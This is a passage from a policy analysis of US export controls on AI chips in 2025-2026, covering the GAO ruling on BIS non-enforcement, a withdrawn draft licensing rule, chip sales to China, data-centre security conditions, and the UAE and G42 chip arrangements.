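BIS's power to suspend a rule by press release was also disputed. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to reject it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the act applied to the announcement. The Commerce Department replied that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

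GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on 12 May. It accepted that the planned rescission was not yet final, but found that the order not to enforce was final. The order applied to everyone and suspended duties to obtain licences and file reports. GAO contrasted it with a year in which the Education Department stopped penalising borrowers for missed student-loan payments, because those borrowers still owed the money. GAO also cited the Commerce Department's statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market as evidence that the order was more than a matter of internal procedure.

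The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule remained legally in effect and that nothing valid excused companies from complying. However, GAO cannot make an agency enforce a rule, and BIS repeated its non-enforcement policy in the guidance later that month. A company that bought chips for Warsaw was safe in practice, but only because BIS followed that policy. This gives a buyer planning a data centre over several years much less predictability than a published rule is supposed to provide.

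### The draft replacement of early 2026

On 26 February 2026 a government website listed a replacement rule as under review by other agencies. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters on 5 March, described a draft whose demands grew with the number of chips:

- An installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could still need a licence. To escape it, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to run software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
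- A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government to Washington, as Saudi Arabia had already given.
- An installation of up to 200,000 chips could also bring visits from US export control officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering a demand for investment in American AI data centres or for security guarantees.

The software condition addressed a weakness in the January 2025 rule, which had exempted small orders without any technical barrier to pooling the chips later. More importantly, the draft had no favoured tier. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would need American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, so exports to Japan and Britain would have needed it as well as exports to India. That would have spared countries the insult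 of being placed in a second tier. The same thresholds would have applied to every country, but each government would still have had to negotiate what it gave in return.

The January 2025 rule did not require anyone to invest in American infrastructure, as the technology site Tom's Hardware pointed out. Investment in a Texas data centre is better understood as a payment than as a security measure, because it does not make chips in Tokyo any harder to steal. It might also leave a foreign government with less money for computing power at home. Saif Khan, a former national security official under President Biden, told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help against diversion but that its worldwide reach suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies. The Commerce Department answered that it would follow its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which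 had promised to invest in the United States.

According to an analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai, a global licensing system was taking shape in which a country might need White House approval to train its own frontier models. The draft might have worked that way for very large clusters, but it did not cover model weights, so a willing developer could still have supplied a country with a finished model.

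The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after the review began. An unnamed official told Reuters it had only ever been a draft. Freifeld, who reported the withdrawal, also quoted a former official who thought it probably reflected disagreement inside the administration about how to pursue AI supremacy while protecting national security.

### Promoting American packages

The administration had more success promoting AI exports than producing a new rule. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to organise exports of complete American AI systems. The resulting American AI Exports Program approves groups of sellers rather than ranking buyers' countries. It was later renamed the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's preferred term "super intelligence".

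According to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology news site ITHome, a full package contains hardware, data systems, models, security measures and industry applications. Approved groups get priority in export licensing and in access to federal finance, and US officials introduce them to foreign buyers. According to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*, the department received 78 applications by the deadline of 30 June 2026 and chose 33 groups in November, led by 19 companies. Selection does not guarantee a contract. From 30 November the department would also accept groups formed for a particular foreign deal and let them supply just the parts that deal needed.

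A government that buys such a package gets working AI sooner than it could build its own, and goes on relying on American suppliers. This may weaken its reasons for trying to build frontier AI without forbidding it to do so. The size of this effect depends on whether the programme changes what buyers do. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, and warned against simply approving deals that companies would have made anyway. Washington gains no new influence by helping with a sale that would have happened regardless. Priority in licensing is also worth nothing to buyers in most former Tier 2 countries, because they need no licence.

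In December 2025 the State Department launched a parallel effort called Pax Silica, a grouping of allied governments meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported in August that the department had started a programme to speed trade in AI-related materials among members. These include Israel, Singapore, India and the UAE, all of which the January 2025 rule had put in Tier 2, so the grouping gave them some of the recognition that the tiers had denied. It did not guarantee them chips, and in November 2026 BIS added Singapore to the countries that need a licence.

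### Selling better chips to China

While partners waited for a replacement rule, BIS eased its policy towards China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall within these limits, but Nvidia's newer B200 does not.

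An exporter could export a chip only if it was already on sale in the United States and the exports did not delay American orders or use up factory capacity American customers needed. An independent American laboratory had to test samples of each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen the people who used its chips remotely, and the exporter had to list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

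BIS also capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, BIS could have licensed up to 100,000 for China. The January 2025 rule would normally have allowed India half that amount over three years, not counting chips covered by exceptions or sent to approved data centres.

Oddly, the policy allowed case-by-case review for a Chinese company that wanted H200s for a data centre in China, but kept the presumption of denial if the company wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia. Tariff revenue may be part of the explanation. Pillsbury describes a 25 per cent tariff, announced alongside the rule, on imported chips in two narrow performance ranges that fit the H200 and the MI325X. These chips are made in Taiwan, and BIS required testing in the United States before they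 went on to China, so the US government could probably collect the tariff when they arrived for testing.

Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, noted in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* that the new export policy was not the awaited replacement for the Diffusion Rule. But it weakened the case for any replacement that capped partners. BIS had justified the 2023 licences and much of the 2025 rule as a way to stop chips reaching China through third countries. That is a poor reason to limit H200 sales to Poland if a company in Shanghai can apply for them directly.

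The argument from diversion still applied. BIS continued to presume that it would deny licenses for the B200 and its successors, so a partner could be a route to chips that China could not buy. Smuggled H200s would also escape the testing, user screening and quantity limit. Sales were slow to follow, and in March 2026 Alper and Nellis reported that security requirements were holding up shipments and might deter Chinese buyers altogether.

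For older chips, though, the only remaining reason to cap exports to a trustworthy partner was to keep it from building its own frontier models. The Trump administration had not given that reason in May 2025, and it would have been awkward to explain to India or Poland while Chinese companies could apply to buy the same chips.

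## Setting security conditions for the recipient

Washington must also decide how recipients have to secure their chips, whether it publishes limits or bargains with each country. BIS's most detailed conditions are for validated end users, the data-centre operators it approves in advance. When it created this status in October 2024, it planned to review each operator's customers and safeguards and to seek assurances from the host country (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A January 2025 rule expanded the conditions into 19 numbered paragraphs, but BIS stopped enforcing it before exporters had to comply, so the standards are untested.

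BIS wanted the conditions to prevent several harms. Chips might leave the site, or a barred customer might rent them. Spies might steal model weights. A rival state might control a supplier or employee. The host government might seize the chips or redirect them to its own projects.

### Chips that leave the site

A validated end user could not transfer advanced chips to a company based in a D:5 country or Macau, or to anyone working for a party under US sanctions. To support this ban, BIS required the user to report every February and August how many chips of each type it had at each facility, and how many it had lost, broken, moved or resold. The user also had to agree on a shipping plan with its supplier, check each delivery against an inventory and report thefts in transit within 30 days. When chips wore out, it had to dispose of them in a way that others could verify.

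Counting chips takes an operator little extra work, because it needs to know what it owns anyway. BIS can compare the reports with exporters' sales records, but only a visit can confirm that the chips are in the building. Sales could go unnoticed between reports or be disguised as breakage. An operator that sold chips in early February would not have to account for them until August. If 2 per cent of 100,000 chips failed in a year, the operator would write off 2,000, and an inspector would need to see the failed chips to know that nobody had sold working ones.

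### Customers who rent

A barred customer can rent chips without taking delivery, so a stock count would not detect the rental. At the time, BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export, and it used the standards to restrict operators instead. A validated end user could not rent chips to a customer based outside Tier 1 to train a closed model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could not knowingly support the armed forces or intelligence services of China and other D:5 countries, or activities such as unlawful surveillance. It also had to keep logs of how customers used its systems.

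The standards for validated end users left open much of the loophole that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad, although Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) described the wider rule as closing it. BIS expressly allowed operators to rent out chips for running finished models, and said it would forbid this only if it placed the same restriction on data centres in the United States. The training ban also did not cover training below the threshold, so it would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting 4,000 H100s for a year. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is half the threshold but more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

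The operator is best placed to check this condition and already collects most of the evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that cloud companies record chip-hours, network traffic and power use for billing. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but those tests used cooperative settings. No one has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a training run between several providers so that none of them sees enough to be suspicious. BIS added its own rules on customer checks in November 2026.

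### Stolen weights

Outside Tier 1, a developer could store the weights of a closed model above the threshold only at a facility that met BIS's security standards. Those standards required devices that held no other organisation's data.

BIS also wanted operators to limit how fast information could flow out. If an interface was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a few defined functions, such as answering questions. Copying the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in six months would take roughly 50 kilobytes per second, equivalent to about 8,000 words of text per second. A service answering several hundred customers at once would exceed this rate, so almost any commercial service running a model of that size would have had to restrict its interface in this way.

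For general security, BIS adopted FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the programme through which the US government checks cloud services before its agencies use them. FedRAMP High has about 400 controls, and BIS named nine more, including one that requires testers to try to get past a building's physical defences. BIS also took some construction rules from the Defense Department's manual for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either a roving guard at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

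A FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to certify compliance every year and make the result available to BIS. BIS did not include cost estimates in the standards. A single guard post staffed around the clock needs about five full-time people, and certification probably costs millions of dollars. These costs would be small for an operator with 40,000 H100s, which would cost more than $900 million at the price implied by Anthropic's estimate, but a heavy burden for a university with a few hundred.

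These costs help explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave operators more time. According to BIS, the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting were not due to apply until 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest. In principle, an operator could have received chips in the summer of 2025 before it needed the guards or the certificate. It would still have needed a credible plan, and Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) says applicants had to attest to the security measures when they applied.

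### Owners, suppliers and staff

A well-guarded building offers little protection if the owner or the head of security works for a rival state. BIS therefore applied the Pentagon's test for foreign influence over defence contractors, looking at an operator's finances, managers, owners and any history of passing on technology illegally. Operators had to disclose Chinese shareholdings and debts, apart from very small stakes in companies listed mainly on Tier 1 stock exchanges. They could not have ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict.

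Another condition required operators to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology, even if they were not American. BIS also applied it to parent companies, so a sovereign wealth fund that owned an operator would have had to change how it invested in China. For a Gulf state, that could cost far more than hiring guards.

Operators also had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in China, and on products that US telecoms regulators list as security threats, such as Huawei's. An inspector can check a data centre's racks for these products quite easily, but the condition is harder to apply where local telephone companies use Huawei equipment, because the data centre has to connect to their networks. BIS's wording left room to argue about whether that connection counted as dependence.

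BIS barred staff who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces from unescorted access to the data centre. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The test concerned work history and present ties, so a Chinese citizen who had spent a whole career in Europe would not automatically fail. Operators can run these checks for a modest cost per person, but they cannot readily confirm what somebody did in China. The checks could miss a false employment record, or an honest employee who later comes under pressure. BIS also required a programme for detecting insider threats, the only one of these measures that might catch an employee who had come under pressure.

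### Seizure by the host government

BIS's security conditions offered the least protection against the host government. An operator needed "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips", but a private company cannot stop its own country's police from entering a building. The operator could prepare to lock its systems, remove customers' data and alert the US government. It also had to install mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering.

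The stronger safeguard was political. If the host seized chips, Washington could end the intergovernmental arrangement that validated status depended on, cutting the host off from future chips. An open seizure would be obvious within hours, but quieter redirection might not be. For example, a minister could tell a state-owned operator to give a national AI laboratory priority over its foreign customers. Every chip would stay in place, the half-yearly count would still be correct, and the operator might describe the change as an ordinary commercial decision.

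### Checks before and after shipment

The conditions also differ in when anyone can check them. In the table, the costs are rough judgements.

| Condition | Who can check it | Main cost | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and foreign ties | BIS and other US agencies, from company records | Possibly selling investments | Before shipment, then again if owners change |
| No Chinese chips or network equipment | An inspector on site | Replacing what is already installed | Before shipment, then by repeat visits |
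| Buildings and networks | An accredited assessor, yearly | Probably millions of dollars | Before shipment if the site is finished |
| Staff vetting | The operator, with government help | Modest for each employee | Before each person gains access |
| Government arrangement | The two governments | Political concessions | The promise before, the conduct after |
| Chip counts | BIS, by visiting | Inspectors' time | After |
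| Limits on customers and training | The operator, with BIS audits | Staff to review logs | After |
| Protection of stored weights | The operator and assessor | Separate hardware, slower connections | Design before, operation after |

Before shipment, BIS can enforce security conditions by refusing to let the chips go. BIS (2026) used this power in its January rule on sales to China, which requires the recipient to demonstrate adequate security procedures. After delivery, the chips keep working even if the owner breaks the conditions. BIS can still revoke the operator's status, refuse new licences and seek legal penalties, but it may struggle to enforce penalties against a foreign company with no American assets.

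Delivering chips in instalments lets BIS check how the operator has handled one shipment before allowing the next. This works best on a country that wants to train leading models, since it will soon need newer chips. The threat of withholding a delivery matters less to a country that only runs finished models for local customers, because its existing stock can last for years. Since November 2026, some changes in how operators use chips they already have can also require new permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

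### American operators, owners and companies

Besides guards and reports, Washington can require that an American company run the site or own the chips, or that the recipient itself become an American company. What the host country can still do depends on which condition Washington sets.

An American operator controls the passwords, the schedule of work and the logs. It answers to US courts, and BIS can audit it more easily. A local company that owns the chips can still train models on them, but only as far as the operator and its contract allow. Its engineers also gain less experience of running a large cluster. The protection may end with the contract, because the owner still has the hardware and can look for another operator. A licence would have to require American operation for the life of the chips, or at least BIS's consent to a change of operator.

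If an American company owns the chips, the local customer cannot legally sell them and keeps none of them when the relationship ends. It can still train on rented capacity, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did with Falcon 180B, until the owner stops supplying it. Requiring American ownership without American operation would mainly prevent resale. An American investor could buy 20,000 chips and lease them all to an Emirati operator for five years, and the operator would decide who used them.

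BIS recognised that different parties might own a data centre's building, guard it, own the chips and secure the network. It told the chips' owner to apply for validated status and warned that the others might have to give written assurances. Perkins Coie read the rule more strictly, as requiring approval for both the owner and the operator. The stricter reading is safer, because under a lease one company can sign the security commitments while another has to carry them out.

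The United States has applied the third condition, that the recipient become American, to two Emirati AI companies. The rule BIS issued in July 2026 lets them receive advanced chips without a licence, but they must become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) identifies them as G42 and its cloud-computing business, Core42.

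A company could become American by registering in Delaware, moving its headquarters and executives, or selling a controlling stake to American investors. Registration alone would subject it to American courts and to orders like the one the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June 2026, but it might keep the same engineers, chips and Emirati shareholders. This condition could therefore leave more training ability in the host country than either of the others, while giving Washington legal power over the results. If control of the company also moved to the United States, the UAE would have a frontier developer on its soil without controlling it, which falls short of frontier entry.

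None of the three conditions limits what a host government does with its own chips. The July rule also allowed UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors, to receive advanced chips without a licence.

BIS increasingly treats American nationality as a substitute for detailed security conditions. Its July rule approved eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, along with their subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster, its November 2026 rule exempted recipients with an American headquarters from the new licence requirement in five countries, subject to reporting. Other private companies in the UAE must ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS says it will consider their compliance record, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined". The January 2025 standards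 were demanding, but applicants could read them before building.

### Could the standards stop a capable state?

FedRAMP High is a standard for protecting American government data, usually in the United States, where the operator can rely on the police and courts. A data centre abroad depends on a foreign government for its electricity, telephone lines and law enforcement, and the standard was not designed for a case in which that government is the adversary.

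An American company's involvement does not guarantee protection against the best hackers. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one of its signing keys to read the email of senior US officials, including Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, whose department writes the export controls. A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for model weights. They judged that the highest level, meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service, could not be achieved at the time. BIS's standards would make theft by criminals or an ordinary insider much harder, but they probably would not stop China's best hackers.

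Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about the hardware. Export controls depend on somebody verifying how a buyer uses chips after the sale, but do not themselves provide a way to do it. The H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, but they were designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could interfere with them. Ansari cites estimates that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. He argues that the realistic aim against a state is tamper-evident equipment, which shows traces of interference, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This would not stop a government from seizing a data centre, but it would make secretly redirecting the chips riskier. The benefit depends on whether Washington, on finding interference, would cut off a partner in which it had invested heavily.

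*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, supports building secure data centres in the Gulf. Egan wrote it two months after President Trump announced deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, when the two governments' security terms were still being developed. She does not expect security alone to be enough. She wants the most advanced training to stay in the United States and its closest allies, with other partners getting enough computing power for less advanced work. She also wants safeguards that prevent the Gulf states from overtaking the United States in computing power. Finally, she recommends giving partners useful AI applications so they have less reason to want their own frontier-scale data centres.

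The January 2025 standards were partly meant to limit which countries could build frontier AI. A validated end user could not train a closed model above the threshold outside Tier 1 without permission, however well it guarded the site. Because BIS exempted published weights, a developer in Riyadh that planned to publish its model could have argued that the ban did not apply. Inspectors would then have had to judge the developer's intentions, because until release the weights would have looked like a closed model's.

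Some knowledge also spreads without anyone breaching a data centre. Egan reports a widespread belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how for its R1 model, perhaps by training on an OpenAI model's answers or through conversations between engineers. BIS's limits on information flow would make it harder to copy weights through an interface, but a paying customer could still collect a model's answers.

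## The United Arab Emirates and G42: chips in exchange for reduced Chinese ties

Washington has directed most of its requests to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in return for AI chips at one company, G42. The company opened in Abu Dhabi in 2018. It runs data centres, sells AI systems to government, health care and finance, and built Jais, a large language model for Arabic. Its chairman since 2021 has been Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president, so American officials who negotiate with G42 are more or less negotiating with the state.

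### G42's Chinese partners and the pressure to drop them

In its early years G42 relied heavily on Chinese companies. Huawei, on a US trade blacklist since 2019, sold it servers and other data-centre equipment (Fortune, 2023). The Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East, lists other ties. During the Covid-19 pandemic G42 worked with BGI, a Chinese genetics company, on detecting the virus, and with the Chinese drugmaker Sinopharm on producing a vaccine. In March 2023 it joined BGI again on a national genome programme, although the US Defense Department had already listed BGI as a Chinese military company. G42 also owned a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

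The background of G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, added to the suspicion. He had run a subsidiary of DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that critics accuse of serious privacy breaches, and had given up his American citizenship for Emirati citizenship. Officials in Washington worried that G42 would pass American technology to its Chinese partners, or that Chinese firms working on the same networks would steal it.

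The UAE and G42 came under pressure from several sources in 2023. White House officials reportedly raised the subject of G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon in June. BIS's licence requirement for chip exports to the UAE followed in October, and The New York Times reported on G42's Chinese ties in November.

In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary. According to the committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), he claimed that Peng was affiliated with a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that supported China's military, and that G42 still had relationships with Huawei and BGI. He asked Raimondo to consider G42 for the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that cannot receive American-controlled goods without a licence. His request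 also covered 13 subsidiaries and affiliates, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). G42 replied that it obeyed all applicable laws and called suggestions otherwise "unfounded and irresponsible".

The Commerce Department never put G42 on the Entity List, which would have been a punishment in Snyder's sense because it would have cut the company off from most American hardware and software. The October 2023 licence requirement was milder because it withheld only advanced chips, which G42 could still earn. The Washington Institute thought that targeting all of G42 would have been a "nonstarter", given how much the UAE's AI plans and its ruling family depended on the company. The institute credited the result to American officials who took specific complaints about one company directly to Emirati leaders, while Congress applied pressure from outside.

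### What G42 gave up, and what stayed

G42 made two main concessions. In December 2023 it said it would phase out hardware purchases from Huawei, and Peng told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides. In February 2024 he said that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024).

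G42 presented this as the completion of an older plan. It said that since 2022 its strategy had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*. But G42 joined a genome programme with BGI in March 2023, which is hard to reconcile with that account.

In July 2024 Bloomberg (2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over G42's China fund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both Lunate and G42, so the investments left G42 but stayed within the businesses he oversees. This matters less for chip security than it may seem, because owning shares in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to a data centre. But it does show that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chaired G42, kept a financial interest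 in Chinese technology after the company had renounced it.

It is harder to judge whether G42 removed the Chinese equipment it already had, which a promise to stop buying from Huawei would not cover. The New York Times reported that G42's later agreement with Microsoft also required it to remove Chinese equipment, and Fortune (2024) carried the White House's account that the deal had pushed Huawei out. Neither government published an inspection that outsiders could use to confirm this. The accounts come from people who wanted the deal to succeed, though American officials had good reason to check before they licensed any chips, and may well have done so in private.

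These promises did not bind the rest of the UAE. Etisalat, a state-controlled telecoms company, had hired Huawei in 2019 to build 5G towers. Emirati organisations announced further deals with Huawei in February, September and December 2023, and another in February 2024, the month G42 announced that it had left China. The country's large sovereign funds, Adia and Mubadala, still invest in China, according to June Park, a political economist interviewed for EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

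The chip deal required one company, G42, to choose between the United States and China, and left the UAE government free to trade with both. A national break with China would have hurt the UAE far more than G42's concessions did, because China is its largest trading partner, with more than $70 billion of non-oil trade in 2022. Washington had made a broader demand before, in a dispute over Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi. In 2021 it revealed that China was building what it considered a military facility there, and the dispute helped derail talks on selling the UAE F-35 fighter jets. Abu Dhabi said it had stopped the work but insisted that the facility was civilian.

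Some members of Congress doubted that G42 had given up its ties to China. In a July 2024 letter to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, the Republican committee chairmen Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar claimed that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese entities, including some that were working to evade American sanctions and export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They did not name the entities. They pointed out that the UAE's president had recently discussed cooperation on AI in Beijing, and they asked the intelligence agencies for a formal assessment before G42 received sensitive technology.

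### Microsoft's investment and the assurances behind it

G42 gained an American investor in return for leaving its Chinese partners. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies planned to build digital infrastructure together in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, as Fortune (2024) reported.

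Microsoft and G42 had worked out the security terms with both governments in what they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement, which the parties did not publish. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud-computing business, Core42, has described the result as a "regulated technology environment". According to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), it combines physical protection against chip diversion with controls on network access to the systems. Reuters reported in 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London. At first, therefore, one of the main means of enforcement was a private contract that Microsoft was responsible for invoking, even though it owned shares in G42 and hoped to sell the company more services.

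The deal had two phases. In the first, Microsoft restricted the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second would involve the chips and other controlled technology, and the companies were still negotiating it in July 2024. McCaul and Moolenaar wanted "significantly more robust" safeguards before the second phase began. They also objected that the administration was moving ahead without consulting Congress and without clear regulations. BIS published such regulations six months later, in the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced them.

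Microsoft said in 2025 that, under licences from the Biden administration, it had accumulated chips in the UAE with computing power equal to 21,500 Nvidia A100s, or about 6,800 H100-equivalents. That was about five times the computing power that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had rented to train Falcon 180B, but Microsoft controlled the chips.

### The May 2025 framework

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. The two governments announced a framework for cooperation on advanced technology. Its main project was a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned 5 gigawatts (GW) of power, starting with a 1 GW centre, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). G42 would build the campus, and American companies would operate much of it.

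Neither government published the number of chips, but Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least until 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest.

These numbers far exceed the limits that BIS had just abandoned. If all the chips were B200s, G42 would receive about 228,000 H100-equivalents a year and the American companies about 910,000. Under the January 2025 rule, an approved Emirati company could have held at most 320,000 in the country in 2027, so G42 would have passed the ceiling in the second year.

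The reported quantity fits the size of the campus. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips, a newer model than the B200, draws roughly 135 kilowatts. After some allowance for cooling, 5 GW could run about 2.5 million of these chips, which is five years' supply at 500,000 a year.

The one-to-four split gave American firms most of the computing power, much as the Diffusion Rule had favoured them over local companies in Tier 2. But G42's own share was now significant, because a company controlling 100,000 new chips a year could, in principle, use them for its own training runs.

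In return, the UAE offered investment as well as security promises. In March 2025 it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Under the framework it also promised to build or finance data centres in America at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones. The data centre commitment addressed a concern, which Anthropic had raised two weeks earlier, that building abroad would displace construction in America.

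The larger pledge amounts to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so it very probably includes investments that Emirati funds would have made anyway.

### Licences and the first deliveries

The framework did not itself permit any exports. BIS still had to license the chips, and it took months to start doing so. According to press reports, licensing was delayed because some officials feared that chips would reach China and because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the UAE to settle its promised American investments first.

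American companies received approvals before G42 did. Microsoft said it had obtained licences in September 2025 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100s. In October, according to press reports, the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, but none for G42. In November, the department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s.

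A GB300 is at least as fast as a B200, so G42's allowance was worth at least 80,000 H100-equivalents. That exceeded the 50,000 that the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole country as its basic quota. In number of chips, it was about a third of the 100,000 a year that Reuters had reported, and this smaller batch let Washington see how G42 handled the chips before approving more.

In May 2026, a year after the framework, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first shipments of Nvidia chips had arrived. He presumably meant the first under the new arrangement, since Microsoft already had chips in the country. He said the Emirates was "doubling down" on American technology, not hedging or diversifying.

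The UAE had little choice but to wait for American approval. According to EnterpriseAM, no rival yet matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, for training, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips needed the same American approvals. The campus was still at an early stage in October 2026. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that G42 expected the first 200 megawatts of its 1 GW cluster, Stargate UAE, to start operating by the end of the year. The 35,000 GB300s would use about a third of those 200 megawatts.

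### Iranian strikes on data centres

In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, attackers hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE and damaged two of the company's data-centre zones. In September Amazon said it could not restore data and resources that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also claimed a strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, which they accused of supplying intelligence to the American military.

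EnterpriseAM's account of the damage covers Amazon's sites but not G42's campus. The strikes still exposed a risk that BIS's January 2025 security standards barely addressed. Guard posts and windowless server halls offer little protection against missiles. Having an American operator may also make a site a more attractive target, if the Revolutionary Guards' stated reason for the Bahrain attack was the real one.

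Park said it was valid to ask whether a site's exposure to attack should affect access to chips. BIS did not address the question when it next changed the rules for the UAE, in July. It cited the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, as a reason to trust the country more.

### The July 2026 rule

The rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 took effect on 10 July 2026, and BIS published it four days later. Squire Patton Boggs found the promotion odd, because the UAE belongs to none of the four international groups through which governments coordinate export controls.

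Promotion to A:5 would ordinarily have ended the licence requirement for AI chips. BIS prevented this in two ways, according to the Federal Register. For weaker data-centre chips, it named the UAE in the paragraph that requires a licence. For the most powerful chips, it kept enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement against the UAE, though it had suspended that requirement for most other countries. The November 2026 rule replaced this makeshift arrangement with a specific requirement for the UAE and kept the exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

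An exporter needs no licence if the company receiving the chips and every end user are approved entities, which BIS has named in a new supplement to the regulations. For example, Oracle and OpenAI are both on the list, so an exporter could ship chips without a licence for Oracle to install at the Abu Dhabi campus for the two companies' use. If one of the end users were an Emirati bank, the exporter would have to apply for a licence.

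BIS set different terms for different recipients. Some recipients can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for close partners that covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites.

| Recipient | Advanced AI chips | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | No | 6 April 2027 |
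| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence | Yes | None |
| MGX | Licence, with a promise of favourable review | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence, unless BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them | Not applicable |

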